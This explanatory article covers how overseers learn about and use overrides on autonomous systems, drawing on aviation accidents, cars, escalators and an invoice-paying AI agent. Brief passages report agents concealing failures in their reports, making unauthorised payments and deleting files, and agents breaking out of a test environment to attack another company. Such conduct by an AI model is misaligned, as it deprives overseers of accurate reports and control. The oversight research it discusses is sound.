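# How overseers learn about and use override mechanisms in autonomous systems

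## What is an override, and how does it differ from approval?

An override is any means by which a person stops or changes what an autonomous system is doing or is about to do. "Autonomous" here covers any machine or program that acts without a person directing each action, from an airliner's autopilot to software that moves money between bank accounts. An overseer is the person whose job is to watch such a system and who can, at least formally, change what it does. Automation has created many such jobs since the late 1960s. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), a chapter in an American survey of research needs, described them as having very high responsibility and very little to do.

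An overseer can also control a system through an approval gate, which stops the system from acting until a person says yes. Approval gates and overrides both let a person prevent a bad action. But if the person does nothing, a system with an approval gate waits, while a system with only an override carries on.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a firm hands its incoming invoices to an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as files, browsers and payment services. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and instructs the bank to pay. The firm's finance manager is the overseer. A €40,000 invoice then arrives from a regular supplier with a new account number, which may be a legitimate change or a sign of fraud.

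If the firm has set up an approval gate, the agent prepares the payment and sends the manager a request. She is on a train and doesn't see it, so the supplier waits for its money. She is an approver in this arrangement because the agent can't make the payment until she agrees to it.

Without the gate, the agent sends the overseer a notification, a message about what the system will do, is doing or has done, and doesn't wait for her consent. Here, it notifies her that the payment will go out at five o'clock. The hours between the message and the payment are the veto window, when she can still prevent the payment. If she is on the same train, the money leaves at five. She is now an overrider, an overseer whose silence lets the action go ahead or stand.

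Her overrides come in four kinds, and they are worth keeping apart because they fail in different ways.

A veto prevents one action before it starts, as when the manager reads the message at noon and rejects the payment. *Collaborative Human–Automation Decision Making* (Cummings and Bruni, 2009) treats a veto as final, so once one party has used it, the other cannot supersede it. By that standard, the manager has something weaker than a veto if the agent can resubmit the same payment an hour later under a new reference.

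A stop halts the system in the middle of its work. If a manager stops an agent after it has made 60 of 200 payments, the remaining 140 stay unpaid, but the stop does not reverse the first 60.

In a takeover, the overseer does the work herself. An experimental robot arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s allowed both stopping and takeover. When the operator pressed the stop button, all action ceased until she signalled the arm to continue. When she pulled on the control stick, she took control of the arm, but if the stick and the arm were in different positions, she could not go on until they matched. The finance manager would have a similar problem. Before she can pay the rest of the batch by hand, she has to find out which invoices the agent has already paid, or she will pay some suppliers twice. Sometimes the system starts the change itself by sending a takeover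 request, a signal that a person must resume control. The agent might send one when it cannot match an invoice to any order.

Reversal means undoing an action after the system has carried it out. The manager asks the bank to recall the €40,000. The recall may need the cooperation of the receiving bank or of whoever now holds the money. A thief will have moved it on, so there may be nothing left to recover, however alert the manager is.

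Refusing a request at an approval gate differs from all four. An approver who refuses a payment overrides nothing, because the payment would not have gone out without her approval. The same person can be both an approver and an overrider. If a firm lets its agent make payments under €500 without asking but requires approval for the rest, a manager can override a small stationery payment but must approve one for €40,000. Her role can also change. If she ticks a box marked "always allow payments to this supplier", she approves once, and later payments to that supplier go out unless she intervenes. An older example is automatic feathering in aircraft, which turns the propeller blades of a failed engine edge-on to the wind to cut drag. Pilots arm the system, which then acts independently and without notifying them first. In several accidents, such systems shut down engines that were working.

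Designers decide whether a system has an override. The Airbus A320's flight computers keep the aircraft within set limits of bank and pitch, which pilots can exceed only by switching off parts of the computer system or flying below its cut-off values. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11, an airliner of about the same age, also has protections, but its pilots can override them by pushing harder on the controls.

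### Ten levels of automation

The best-known attempt to classify such arrangements came from work on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms, particularly how that control changes with the degree of automation. Its ten-level scale is still used beyond underwater robotics, usually in the version Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated in 2000.

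At level 1 the computer offers no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and suggests one at level 4. The person still decides and acts at all four levels. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person. Approval turns into override in levels 5 to 9, which the table applies to the invoice agent.

| Level | What the computer does | What the overseer learns | What her silence does |
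|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Acts if she approves | The proposed payment, beforehand | Blocks the payment |
| 6 | Allows her a limited time to veto, then acts | The coming payment, beforehand | Lets it go ahead when the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs her | The payment, once it has gone | Lets it stand |
| 8 | Acts, and informs her if she asks | Whatever she thinks to ask about | Lets it stand, and leaves her in the dark |
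| 9 | Acts, and informs her if it chooses | Whatever the computer selects | Lets it stand, perhaps without her knowing there was a payment |

The agent's work can be identical in every row, where it reads the same invoice and reaches the same conclusion. Even the messages at levels 5 and 6 might differ only in their last line, but no reply blocks the action at level 5 and lets it proceed at level 6. At level 7 the message comes after the action instead of before it, so the overseer can no longer veto the action and can only try to reverse it. From level 7 to level 9 the overseer is told less, although the computer's authority to act stays the same.

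Cummings and Bruni place the Patriot, an American anti-missile system, at level 6. It notifies the operator of a target and fires unless the operator vetoes within about fifteen seconds. They report that Patriots killed three NATO airmen because the operators could not establish in that time that the targets were friendly aircraft. The MD-11 aircraft works at level 7 after most component failures, reconfiguring the affected system before alerting the crew, because its designers preferred to automate whatever they would otherwise have told the pilot to do.

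The scale doesn't cover whether the overseer at level 7 can do anything about an action once she is told of it, which for a payment depends mostly on the banks. Authors also interpret the scale differently. Cummings and Bruni describe levels 7 to 10 as ones at which people may only accept or veto what the computer presents, which conflicts with a level 7 at which the computer has already acted. Their larger criticism is that the scale deals with who has authority over the final decision but barely covers who works out the options. So they score three roles separately, from 2 (the human does it all) to −2 (the automation does): a moderator who keeps the process moving, a generator who produces possible solutions, and a decider who picks one and holds the veto. They score the Patriot at −2, −2 and 1. On paper, the operator has more say than the machine in the final decision, but the machine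 sets the pace and gives her only one option, so it is unclear how much control she really has.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. For example, an invoice agent can read and match documents with no human involvement but still wait for approval before it pays.

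### Consent, exception and the loop

Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA around 1990, described two styles of managing an automated aircraft. Under management by consent, the pilot is an approver. The automation pursues its assigned goals but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. The earliest example Billings knew of was the A320, which will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot takes an enabling action. Under management by exception, the pilot is an overrider, because the automation does everything the flight requires unless the pilot objects.

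Cummings and Bruni attach the two terms to levels 5 and 6. Billings used the second more broadly, to include a flight management system that flies a whole programmed route without announcing each turn and allowing time for objections. The pilot's power there is mostly to change the instructions or take over. He also noted that one could stretch "consent" to cover the yaw damper, a device that steadies an aircraft's nose from side to side, because pilots can switch it off. That is too broad, since the damper works while the pilot does nothing, and an off switch is an override. Billings was more persuasive when he insisted that consent be informed, and worried about how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. Part of the danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or action even when other evidence shows it is wrong, which can also affect people who hold an override.

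Writers on autonomous weapons distinguish between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop." In a 2012 report for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty classified weapons by the human's role in their use. A weapon with a human in the loop acts only when a person triggers it. A weapon with a human on the loop can act by itself, but a person can abort the action. A weapon with a human out of the loop acts without human involvement. The human in the loop is therefore an approver, and the human on the loop, like the Patriot's operator, is an overrider.

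Elsewhere people use the words much more loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define human-in-the-loop as an approach in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. That takes in approvers and overriders alike, and also someone who labels training examples and has no power over any particular payment. They trace the breadth to separate lineages that have run together: in aviation the human is there to prevent unintended harm, in weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply material for further training. An article on SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, draws the line somewhere else again. It recounts a long debate among pilots and air traffic controllers over whether operators should stay in the loop or become supervisors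 of automation, which would seem to put even an approver outside. (The article's own answer is that the choice is not binary, and that the real argument is over which level of automation to use.)

Human-factors researchers also use the term in a psychological sense, calling a person "out of the loop" when she has lost track of what the system is doing, whatever her formal powers. A finance manager who approves two hundred payments without reading them is in the loop by Docherty's definition but out of it in this sense. When a vendor or regulator promises a human in the loop, it is better to ask what happens if that human stays silent, because the phrase alone doesn't specify this.

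### Why AI agents make the difference matter

Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. If the invoice agent takes a dozen steps per invoice (opening files, querying the ledger, writing to a supplier), a batch of two hundred comes to 2,400 actions. At thirty seconds each, approving them all would take the manager twenty hours, so the agent would save her little or no time. A firm that wants the benefit of the agent will therefore require approval for a few actions and rely on overrides for the rest. How well overseers perform under each arrangement is an empirical question.

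Choosing which actions to gate is harder because many mistakes are hard to undo. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents may silently delete files, make unauthorised payments and expose private data. A firm with a backup can restore a file, and a bank can sometimes recall a payment, but nobody can make strangers forget what they have read. Reversal doesn't work for exposed data, so the overseer has to be able to approve or veto the action beforehand, or at the latest stop it before the data is exposed. Mitchell and colleagues also cite work in which agents' reports concealed their failures, so she can't rely too heavily on being informed afterwards.

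A request for approval also shows the overseer that she may refuse, because it puts a question on the screen and the agent waits for her answer. A notification that the agent has acted doesn't have to mention an override, so she may need to know about it already. For example, the message "Paid €40,000 to the supplier" is complete and truthful, but it would not tell a manager who has never heard of a bank recall that such a thing exists.

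## Why does an override fail if the overseer does not know about it?

The finance manager who has never heard of a bank recall is one example of a general problem. An override changes what a system does only if somebody operates it, and nobody can decide to operate it without some idea that it exists. So if nobody in a position to use an override knows about it, the system behaves as if the engineers had never built one, unless someone triggers it by luck.

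An approval gate doesn't depend on the manager knowing about it, because the payment stays blocked if the manager does nothing. Fuses and pressure-relief valves also work whether or not anyone knows about them, but they aren't overrides, since nobody has to operate them. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt dangerous technologies, Perez (2026) notes that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and only then summons a person. A designer who doubts that overseers will know about an override has a reason to look first for a device that works without them.

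Reflexes are a possible objection to the second premise. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) imagine someone who sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button without thinking. They count this as a real decision made in a split second, though they allow that others may call it an instinctive reaction. Either way, the person reaches for the button because they learned earlier that it was there.

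The phrase "some idea" in the third premise is deliberately weak, because the argument only requires that the option occur to the overseer. A person who guesses that holding down the power button might stop a machine can try it without knowing that it will work.

Overseers sometimes don't know about an override because someone chose not to tell them. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise the stop buttons on its escalators, for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. The authority ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Its fear was reasonable, because an abrupt stop can throw people off their feet, but its silence also kept people who might have helped from learning about the buttons. Bystanders might not have pressed even a well-marked button. In 2026, riders near Boston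 walked past a man dying on an escalator and a marked stop button. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, after a publicity campaign about the buttons, it was stopped within about two minutes.

### Four things to know about one override

An overseer can know that an override exists and still be unable to use it. Suppose the invoice agent will send €40,000 at five o'clock unless the finance manager rejects the payment in the bank's online portal. She has to know that she can reject it and how to do so. If she replies "don't pay this" to the agent's message and nothing processes the replies, the payment will still go out. She also has to know when to reject a payment, which here means noticing before five that this invoice, one of two hundred, has a new account number. Finally, she has to know that she has the authority to reject it. If she believes that only the treasurer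 does, she may miss the deadline while looking for the treasurer.

The overseer can learn most of this in advance. She can learn once, from a manual or an hour's training, that the portal has a reject button and where it is. But she has to work out from the situation, every time, that a particular invoice is fraudulent. Whether she has the authority to use the button depends on the firm rather than on the software.

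People given an oversight job do ask about that last point. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of student tests. Participants had twenty minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, and were given a sample solution and the AI's marks. Many went through the tests one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. When participants discussed what would have helped, a clear understanding of their role, responsibilities and tasks emerged as one of the four main requirements. The workshops were small and did not measure whether anyone used an override, but they suggest that people can have the material they need for a check and still be unsure what they are supposed to do with it.

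In more dangerous workplaces, people may be unsure who is allowed to shut down a plant. Perez writes that California changed its refinery rules after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Employers must now authorize every employee to recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one. An employee who does not know about this authority gains little from it.

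### Where this knowledge fits among the conditions of effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer needs four things to do this reliably.

The first is causal power, which they define as the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world. What counts as sufficient depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking. She also needs epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation in which she is deciding. The third condition is self-control, meaning that she can choose any action open to her and follow it through, which she can't do if she is drunk, exhausted or so bored that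 her attention drifts. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. A racist overseeing the university's ranking tool might meet the other three conditions and use his position to mark down the applicants he dislikes.

On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues add that the first three together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting.

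Knowing about the override is part of epistemic access. Their list of what an overseer needs to understand includes "which means of influencing the system exist" and what effects an intervention would have. They also assume that she has basic knowledge, "such as what a stop button is". That assumption is fair, but knowing what a stop button is doesn't tell her whether the machine in front of her has one, where it is, or whether pressing it once is enough.

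One could argue that an overseer who doesn't know about an override also lacks causal power, depending on what "power" means. Someone who doesn't know the combination to a safe can physically dial the right digits, so in one sense she has the power to open it, but in another sense she doesn't. An overseer who has never heard of an override lacks power in the second sense. The definition of self-control raises a similar difficulty, since nobody can decide for a path of action she is unaware of. But Sterz and colleagues say that a person can have self-control without epistemic access, so they must mean only the paths she knows about.

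Epistemic access is still the more useful heading for this failure, because the remedy is to tell the overseer about the override rather than to repair it. Sterz and colleagues draw the decision situation as a diagram in which lines represent the actions a person could take and lead to their consequences. An override that the overseer doesn't know about would appear as a line in the engineer's diagram but not in the overseer's.

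The overseer's permission to use the override fits less neatly into Sterz and colleagues' scheme. Her belief about whether she has permission is a matter of knowledge, but the permission itself isn't. Perez separates the two by asking what can physically be stopped, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. In one of his scenarios, an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. Sterz and colleagues would correctly say that the child lacks causal power. Perez's questions make it easier to see that the oven needs a switch that anyone in the kitchen can use.

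If responsibility requires knowledge, an overseer whom nobody told about an override is not to blame for leaving it unused, though the people who gave her the job may be. An overseer who thinks she has no override might also feel less able to judge what is going on. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight involving a drone crash, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The finding about knowledge concerns how much participants felt they knew, which may differ from what they did know.

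### How the conditions combine

A simple calculation helps to compare the ways in which an override can fail. Suppose a system is about to do something harmful and an override could prevent it. The override succeeds only if the device works, the overseer knows of it, she can operate it, she notices the need in time, and she is willing and authorised to act:

P(success) = P(works) × P(knows, if it works) × P(can operate it, if she knows) × P(notices in time, if all that holds) × P(willing and authorised, if all that holds)

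Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so multiplying them does not require the conditions to be independent. For example, the 0.9 for operating the override means that 90% of the overseers who know about it can operate it. The figures are illustrative guesses, not measurements of any real system.

| Condition | Illustrative probability | Chance of success if this condition alone were certain |
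|---|---|---|
| The device works | 0.99 | 39% |
| The overseer knows of it | 0.80 | 48% |
| She can operate it | 0.90 | 43% |
| She notices the need in time | 0.60 | 64% |
| She is willing and authorised | 0.90 | 43% |

The five probabilities multiply to a success rate of about 38%, even though the device itself works 99 times in 100. Making the device perfect would add less than half a percentage point, while making sure every overseer knows about it would raise the rate to about 48%. In general, making a condition certain divides the success rate by that condition's old probability, so the least likely condition offers the most room for improvement. If no overseer knows about the device, the success rate is zero.

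With these figures, though, noticing the need to intervene matters more than knowing about the override, and in fast systems it may matter far more. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research on automated vehicles in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking control. If harm arrives within ten seconds, few of them will act in time, even if they know the controls well.

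The 48% figure is also a little high because it assumes that overseers who have just learned about the override use it as well as those who already knew. If only half of the newly informed overseers could operate it, and nothing else changed, the rate would rise to 44% instead. But learning about the override could also increase the rate, since overseers who know they can reject a payment have a reason to look at payments more closely and might notice more of the bad ones.

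### Three flights of the Boeing 737 MAX

The record of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents is more complicated than pilots dying because nobody had told them about a system. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first crash, covers two flights of the same aircraft on consecutive days, the first of which landed safely.

The MAX had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which operated during manual flight with the flaps up. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It did this without needing the pilots' approval, and according to KNKT, neither the flight manual nor the crews' training mentioned MCAS.

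The pilots could still override MCAS. They could trim the nose back up with a switch on the control wheel, which interrupted MCAS until it started again. They could also cut power to the electric trim with a pair of cut-out switches and adjust the stabilizer by hand. The cut-out switches were part of a standard procedure for a "runaway stabilizer", one that moves without a command from the pilots. The crews therefore had a procedure that would stop MCAS, even though they had no information about MCAS itself.

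On 28 October 2018 mechanics in Denpasar fitted a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees wrong, and their test did not reveal the error. Just after take-off on that night's flight to Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, falsely warning of a stall, and it continued for about 96 minutes. He compared the instruments, worked out that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, told them the aircraft was diving. After the stabilizer had moved nose-down three times by itself, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided that this was a runaway stabilizer and used the cut-out switches, which stopped the unwanted movement. The switches worked even though he misidentified the system responsible, which he reported to the airline as the Speed Trim System, an older function of the 737.

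The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning as Lion Air 610, with 189 people on board and the same fault. The captain asked the first officer to carry out the steps for unreliable airspeed, which pilots are supposed to know by heart. More than three and a half minutes passed before the first officer found the checklist and began to read it. KNKT's timeline shows seventeen activations of MCAS over roughly the next four minutes, and each time the crew trimmed the nose back up. Meanwhile, air traffic controllers kept giving them new headings. After the captain handed over control, the first officer's corrections were too short to hold the nose up, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing everyone on board.

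The crew of Lion Air 610 were overriding MCAS for most of the flight, but each override lasted only seconds. KNKT found that they did not identify the runaway stabilizer. Of the four things an overseer has to know, they mainly lacked knowledge of when to use the runaway stabilizer procedure. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would readily notice unintended stabilizer movement and, if it was continuous, would recognise a runaway and follow that procedure. On this flight, the movement stopped whenever the captain trimmed and then resumed, while the column shook and several other alerts were active.

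A description of MCAS in the manual would probably have helped, because the crew could have learned from it what this pattern meant. The crew on 28 October managed without one, but they had a third pilot watching, and their captain knew the sensor had been replaced and had handed over the flying, which left him freer to think. Their success is weak evidence that an ordinary crew of two could have managed.

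Before the third flight, in November 2018, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration had warned MAX crews about erroneous nose-down trim and directed them to the runaway stabilizer procedure. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on that third flight, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, shortly after take-off. KNKT, summarising the early Ethiopian findings, says that the crew carried out the procedure, moved the switch to cut-out, and then found that the manual trim was not working. The recorder shows four automatic nose-down commands but only three stabilizer movements, which is consistent with the motor having no power during one of the commands. Near the end of the flight the electric trim came back on and MCAS moved the stabilizer again. All 157 people on board died.

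These pilots knew that the override existed, how to work it, when they needed it and that it was theirs to use, but they lacked causal power. The cut-out switches stopped further movement but did not reverse the movement that had already happened, and the hand-operated trim, which should have reversed it, did not help them. In the calculation above, this failure belongs in the first row of the table.

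Investigators still disagree about the crew's part in this. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) describes an Ethiopian report that blamed Boeing alone and concluded that repeated nose-down inputs had put the aircraft in an "unrecoverable" dive. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2023) objected that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. A crew that had handled the aircraft differently might have kept enough control to use the manual trim. The dispute is about skill and workload, and telling a crew that an override exists doesn't solve either problem.

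### Knowing the override but not how it works

In two older accidents, the outcome depended on knowing how to operate an override. In August 2009 Mark Saylor, an off-duty California highway patrol officer, was driving a Lexus on loan from a dealer when a floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal. The car had a start button instead of a key. A short press switched the engine off when the car was parked, but the driver had to hold the button for about three seconds when the car was moving. Saylor and his three passengers died when the car crashed at high speed near San Diego.

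Nobody survived to say what the driver tried, so the button is not the proven cause of his failure to stop. The design can still mislead drivers. A driver who gives the button his usual quick press gets no response, and may reasonably conclude that it doesn't work while the car is moving. He then gives up on an override that would have saved him. He could also shift into neutral, but he has to think of that while steering a car that is still gaining speed.

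On China Airlines flight 140, the pilots' attempt at an override made matters worse. As the Airbus A300 approached Nagoya in April 1994, the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around mode, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs. With the autopilot engaged in that mode, the pilots pushed the control column forward to keep descending. A firm push disconnects the autopilot on some airliners, but it didn't on this one in go-around mode, and the autopilot kept trimming the stabilizer further nose-up. By the time the crew disconnected it, the aircraft was so far out of trim that it pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

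A button on the control wheel would have disconnected the autopilot at the start. Airbus had already offered airlines a modification that would also let pilots disconnect the autopilot by pushing firmly on the wheel, but China Airlines had not yet installed the modification on this aircraft. The pilots were already doing something that felt like taking control, so they had less reason to look for the button than an overseer with no idea how to intervene.

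### Three objections

An overseer doesn't need to know every override, as long as she knows an adequate one and recognises when it applies. It can be a general way to stop the machine, such as pulling the plug, shifting into neutral or cutting the power to the trim. On the flight of 28 October, the captain used a procedure written for runaway stabilizers in general to stop a system he had no information about. The crew of Lion Air 610 didn't recognise that this procedure applied.

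A general stop also has to be safe, as it usually is on an escalator. Perez points out that abruptly halting a chemical plant can release heat, pressure or toxic material that the running process was keeping under control, so operators have to shut it down in a set order. An operator who knows only how to cut the power may be more dangerous than one who knows nothing and calls a colleague.

A second objection is that the overseer need not know about the override as long as somebody does. This is also correct in principle, since the first premise requires only that *somebody* operate the override, and this sometimes happens. Perez notes that when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

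It is hard to get knowledge of an override to the right person before she needs it. On the night of 28 October, one Lion Air captain knew that the cut-out switches would bring this particular aircraft under control. After landing, he told the engineer about the disagreeing instruments and a warning light, but not about the shaking column or the switches, which were back in their normal position. He also filed a safety report with the airline, saying that the trim had run the wrong way. The safety department acknowledged it at about half past eight the next morning, roughly two hours after Lion Air 610 had crashed. KNKT adds that the cockpit recorder picked up no discussion by the new crew of the aircraft's previous problem.

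The third objection is that people can find an override for themselves, which is often true when they have time and their experiments do no harm. A finance manager who has never heard of a recall can ring the bank and ask. The Lion Air captain learned by experimenting. A few minutes after using the cut-out switches, he turned the power back on, saw the nose-down trimming return almost at once, and switched the power off again for the rest of the flight. He could learn this way because he had enough altitude and could undo the test.

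Saylor had neither time nor a safe way to experiment. People who experiment under pressure can also draw the wrong conclusion, such as deciding that a start button is useless because a short press did nothing. So the objection holds for slow systems with reversible actions. It is much weaker for an agent that can make an irreversible payment in seconds, because the payment may go through before the manager finds the reject button.

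### An override that is missing or broken

The opposite problem occurs when an overseer relies on an override she does not have. Sterz and colleagues call such overrides "pseudo-options". Their examples are a stop button that malfunctions and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. In both cases, the overseer seems able to influence the system but lacks the causal power to do so, and she may see no sign of this.

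Trusting an override that doesn't work can be more dangerous than not knowing that one exists. A manager who knows that she can't stop the agent may keep its payments small, or refuse to run it at all. If she trusts a stop button that doesn't work, she may let the agent handle large payments and watch it less closely, and she finds out that the button doesn't work only when she presses it. Perez gives the example of a Saudi petrochemical plant where, in 2017, investigators found malware that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Until then, the operators had no reason to doubt that their last safeguard was intact.

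An overseer may also not know that a warning is missing. Boeing's description of the MAX included an alert for disagreement between the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the air. But the software displayed the alert only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had chosen not to have. The sensors on its aircraft differed by 21 degrees, but no alert appeared. KNKT believes that if the alert had appeared on 28 October, the crew would most likely have reported it, and the matching maintenance procedure would have exposed the faulty sensor. Anyone who believed the alert was fitted could have taken its absence as a sign that the sensors agreed.

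An override may work on an AI agent and still stop less than the overseer thinks. Perez observes that a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent. The finance manager might press stop at four o'clock, see the agent go idle and leave for the day. If the agent sent the €40,000 payment instruction to the bank that morning, the bank will still make the payment at five.

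## How do overseers learn that an override exists and how to use it?

The finance manager could learn about the reject button from a manual, a training session, a label, her screen, practice, or a message that appears when she needs the button. She can learn from most of these that the button exists and how to use it, but fewer help her know when to press it.

Most of the measured evidence is about car drivers, because driver assistance has made millions of people overseers without testing whether they can do the job. Researchers have mainly studied adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance from the car ahead, and lane centring, which steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Drivers can override both by braking or steering, which they already know how to do, so this research is mostly about whether people know *when* to override. It tells us less about overseeing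 AI agents, whose users may not know that an override exists.

Many drivers don't know when to override driver assistance. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* (2023) surveyed 287 users of driver assistance in China and rated only 27 (9%) as having a relatively strong understanding of adaptive cruise control and lane centering. It also reviews a 2021 survey in which 47% of owners held false beliefs about adaptive cruise control, for example that it has no difficulty with a stationary vehicle ahead. In a 2018 survey by the American motoring organisation AAA, reported by Digital Trends, 79% of respondents gave no sign of knowing that blind-spot monitoring can miss vehicles passing at very high speed. A driver who expects the car to deal with an obstacle may brake too late.

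### Manuals

A manual can explain that an override exists, how to operate it and, in general terms, when to use it. Its main weakness is that many people don't read it. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2018 survey of people who had bought early cars with both functions. The manual was their most common source of information, yet fewer than half had consulted it. Many had learned by trial and error or made no effort to learn.

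The person who received the manual may also not be the person driving. Greatbatch and colleagues cite research on fatal crashes in which someone other than the registered owner was driving roughly two in five of the vehicles. *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 3,466 drivers, including people who had bought used cars or had recently rented or borrowed one. Almost three-quarters of buyers had tried to learn about their adaptive cruise control, mostly by driving with it or consulting the manual. Most renters and borrowers had not read about the systems in the manual, but most of those whose car had the systems used them. Few had been told about them by the person or company that provided the car, though this was about twice as common among borrowers as among renters. The survey used an online convenience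 sample, so these proportions may not hold for drivers in general. Similarly, when one employee sets up the invoice agent and another takes over monitoring it, the second may not have received the instructions.

It is less clear how much the missing information matters. IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, describes a survey of 402 new-car and 362 used-car buyers in *Information on advanced features is less likely to reach used car buyers*. The survey found that used-car buyers were less likely to receive this information. Mason and colleagues found that new-car buyers rated their own understanding of adaptive cruise control more highly than used-car buyers did. When the researchers tested both groups, they found no difference, and both had a moderate but incomplete understanding. Any extra information the new-car buyers received seems to have increased their confidence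 more than their knowledge.

Reading the manual does not guarantee understanding either. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), a research charity, compared drivers with a strong and a weak understanding of driver assistance. The strong group had learned by trial and error and the weak group from the manual. The strong group was also six years younger on average and trusted the technology less, so the manual may not explain the difference. But some owners do find manuals confusing. Drivers in focus groups cited by Greatbatch and colleagues complained that manuals were not specific to their version of the car. A manual can also omit a system, as the 737 MAX's did.

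### Training

Training gives overseers the information directly, but car owners rarely get much of it from dealers. More than 75% of the participants in those focus groups had received some instruction at a dealership, but less than 17% described it as formal. *Drivers baffled by car safety assistance systems* (Rosamond, 2025) reports that in a British survey by the consultancy DG Cities, 40% of drivers did not get enough information about these systems when they bought their cars.

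Training reliably improves what drivers know, but it's harder to show that it makes them better at overriding. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding*, ran two experiments with 60 drivers each. In the first, everyone learned what each function did, how to switch it on and off, and where it was unreliable. One group also answered questions and received feedback, and another had extra material on distraction and misplaced trust. In the second, half the drivers trained by video and half in a real car. Within each half, some watched a demonstration and others practised. Those who practised in the car drove it on a closed course.

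All 120 drivers then faced simulated situations that the automation was not designed to handle. Their knowledge had generally improved, most of all with feedback, and training in the car had taught them more than video had. But Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that any type of training led to significantly better decisions about when to deactivate the system. Each group had only about 15 to 20 people, and every driver had received some training, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, a high score on a test after training is poor evidence that an overseer will step in at the right time.

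Studies of written instructions are a little more encouraging. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* summarises a 2020 simulator study in which drivers who had read an information booklet responded faster when they had to take over and held a steadier position in the lane. In a 2019 comparison, reading a manual, watching an expert and using a multimedia presentation all helped. Practice may well be better than reading, but these results suggest that reading can help too.

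Another problem is getting people to take the training. Greatbatch and colleagues asked volunteers to drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E along a 107-mile route using its partial automation. They left a flip-book on the passenger seat and gave half the drivers a video to watch while parked. The other half could play short interactive lessons at set points on the drive. Nobody told the drivers to use any of these materials, but more than 80% of those with the interactive lessons completed most or all of them. Drivers were significantly more likely to report using the interactive lessons than the video or the flip-book. However, the researchers had chosen a quiet route and safe places for the lessons, which a carmaker could not do for every journey, and they did not test whether the lessons worked.

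The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, advises organisations to train the people who supervise automated decisions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends teaching these operators how the system works, what it cannot do, which procedures to follow, why they are overseeing it, and how to regain control or correct it. Where a decision has no clear right answer, such as whether a comment is offensive, operators also need criteria for judging it. The training should include examples of the system failing, because research has found that seeing failures can reduce automation bias. For the finance manager, that might mean looking at twenty past invoices, three of them fraudulent, and deciding which to reject.

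The EDPS also wants training to suit people with different levels of experience, and warns that in some fields only an expert can judge the system's output. Someone overseeing software that looks for disease in medical scans may need to be a radiologist.

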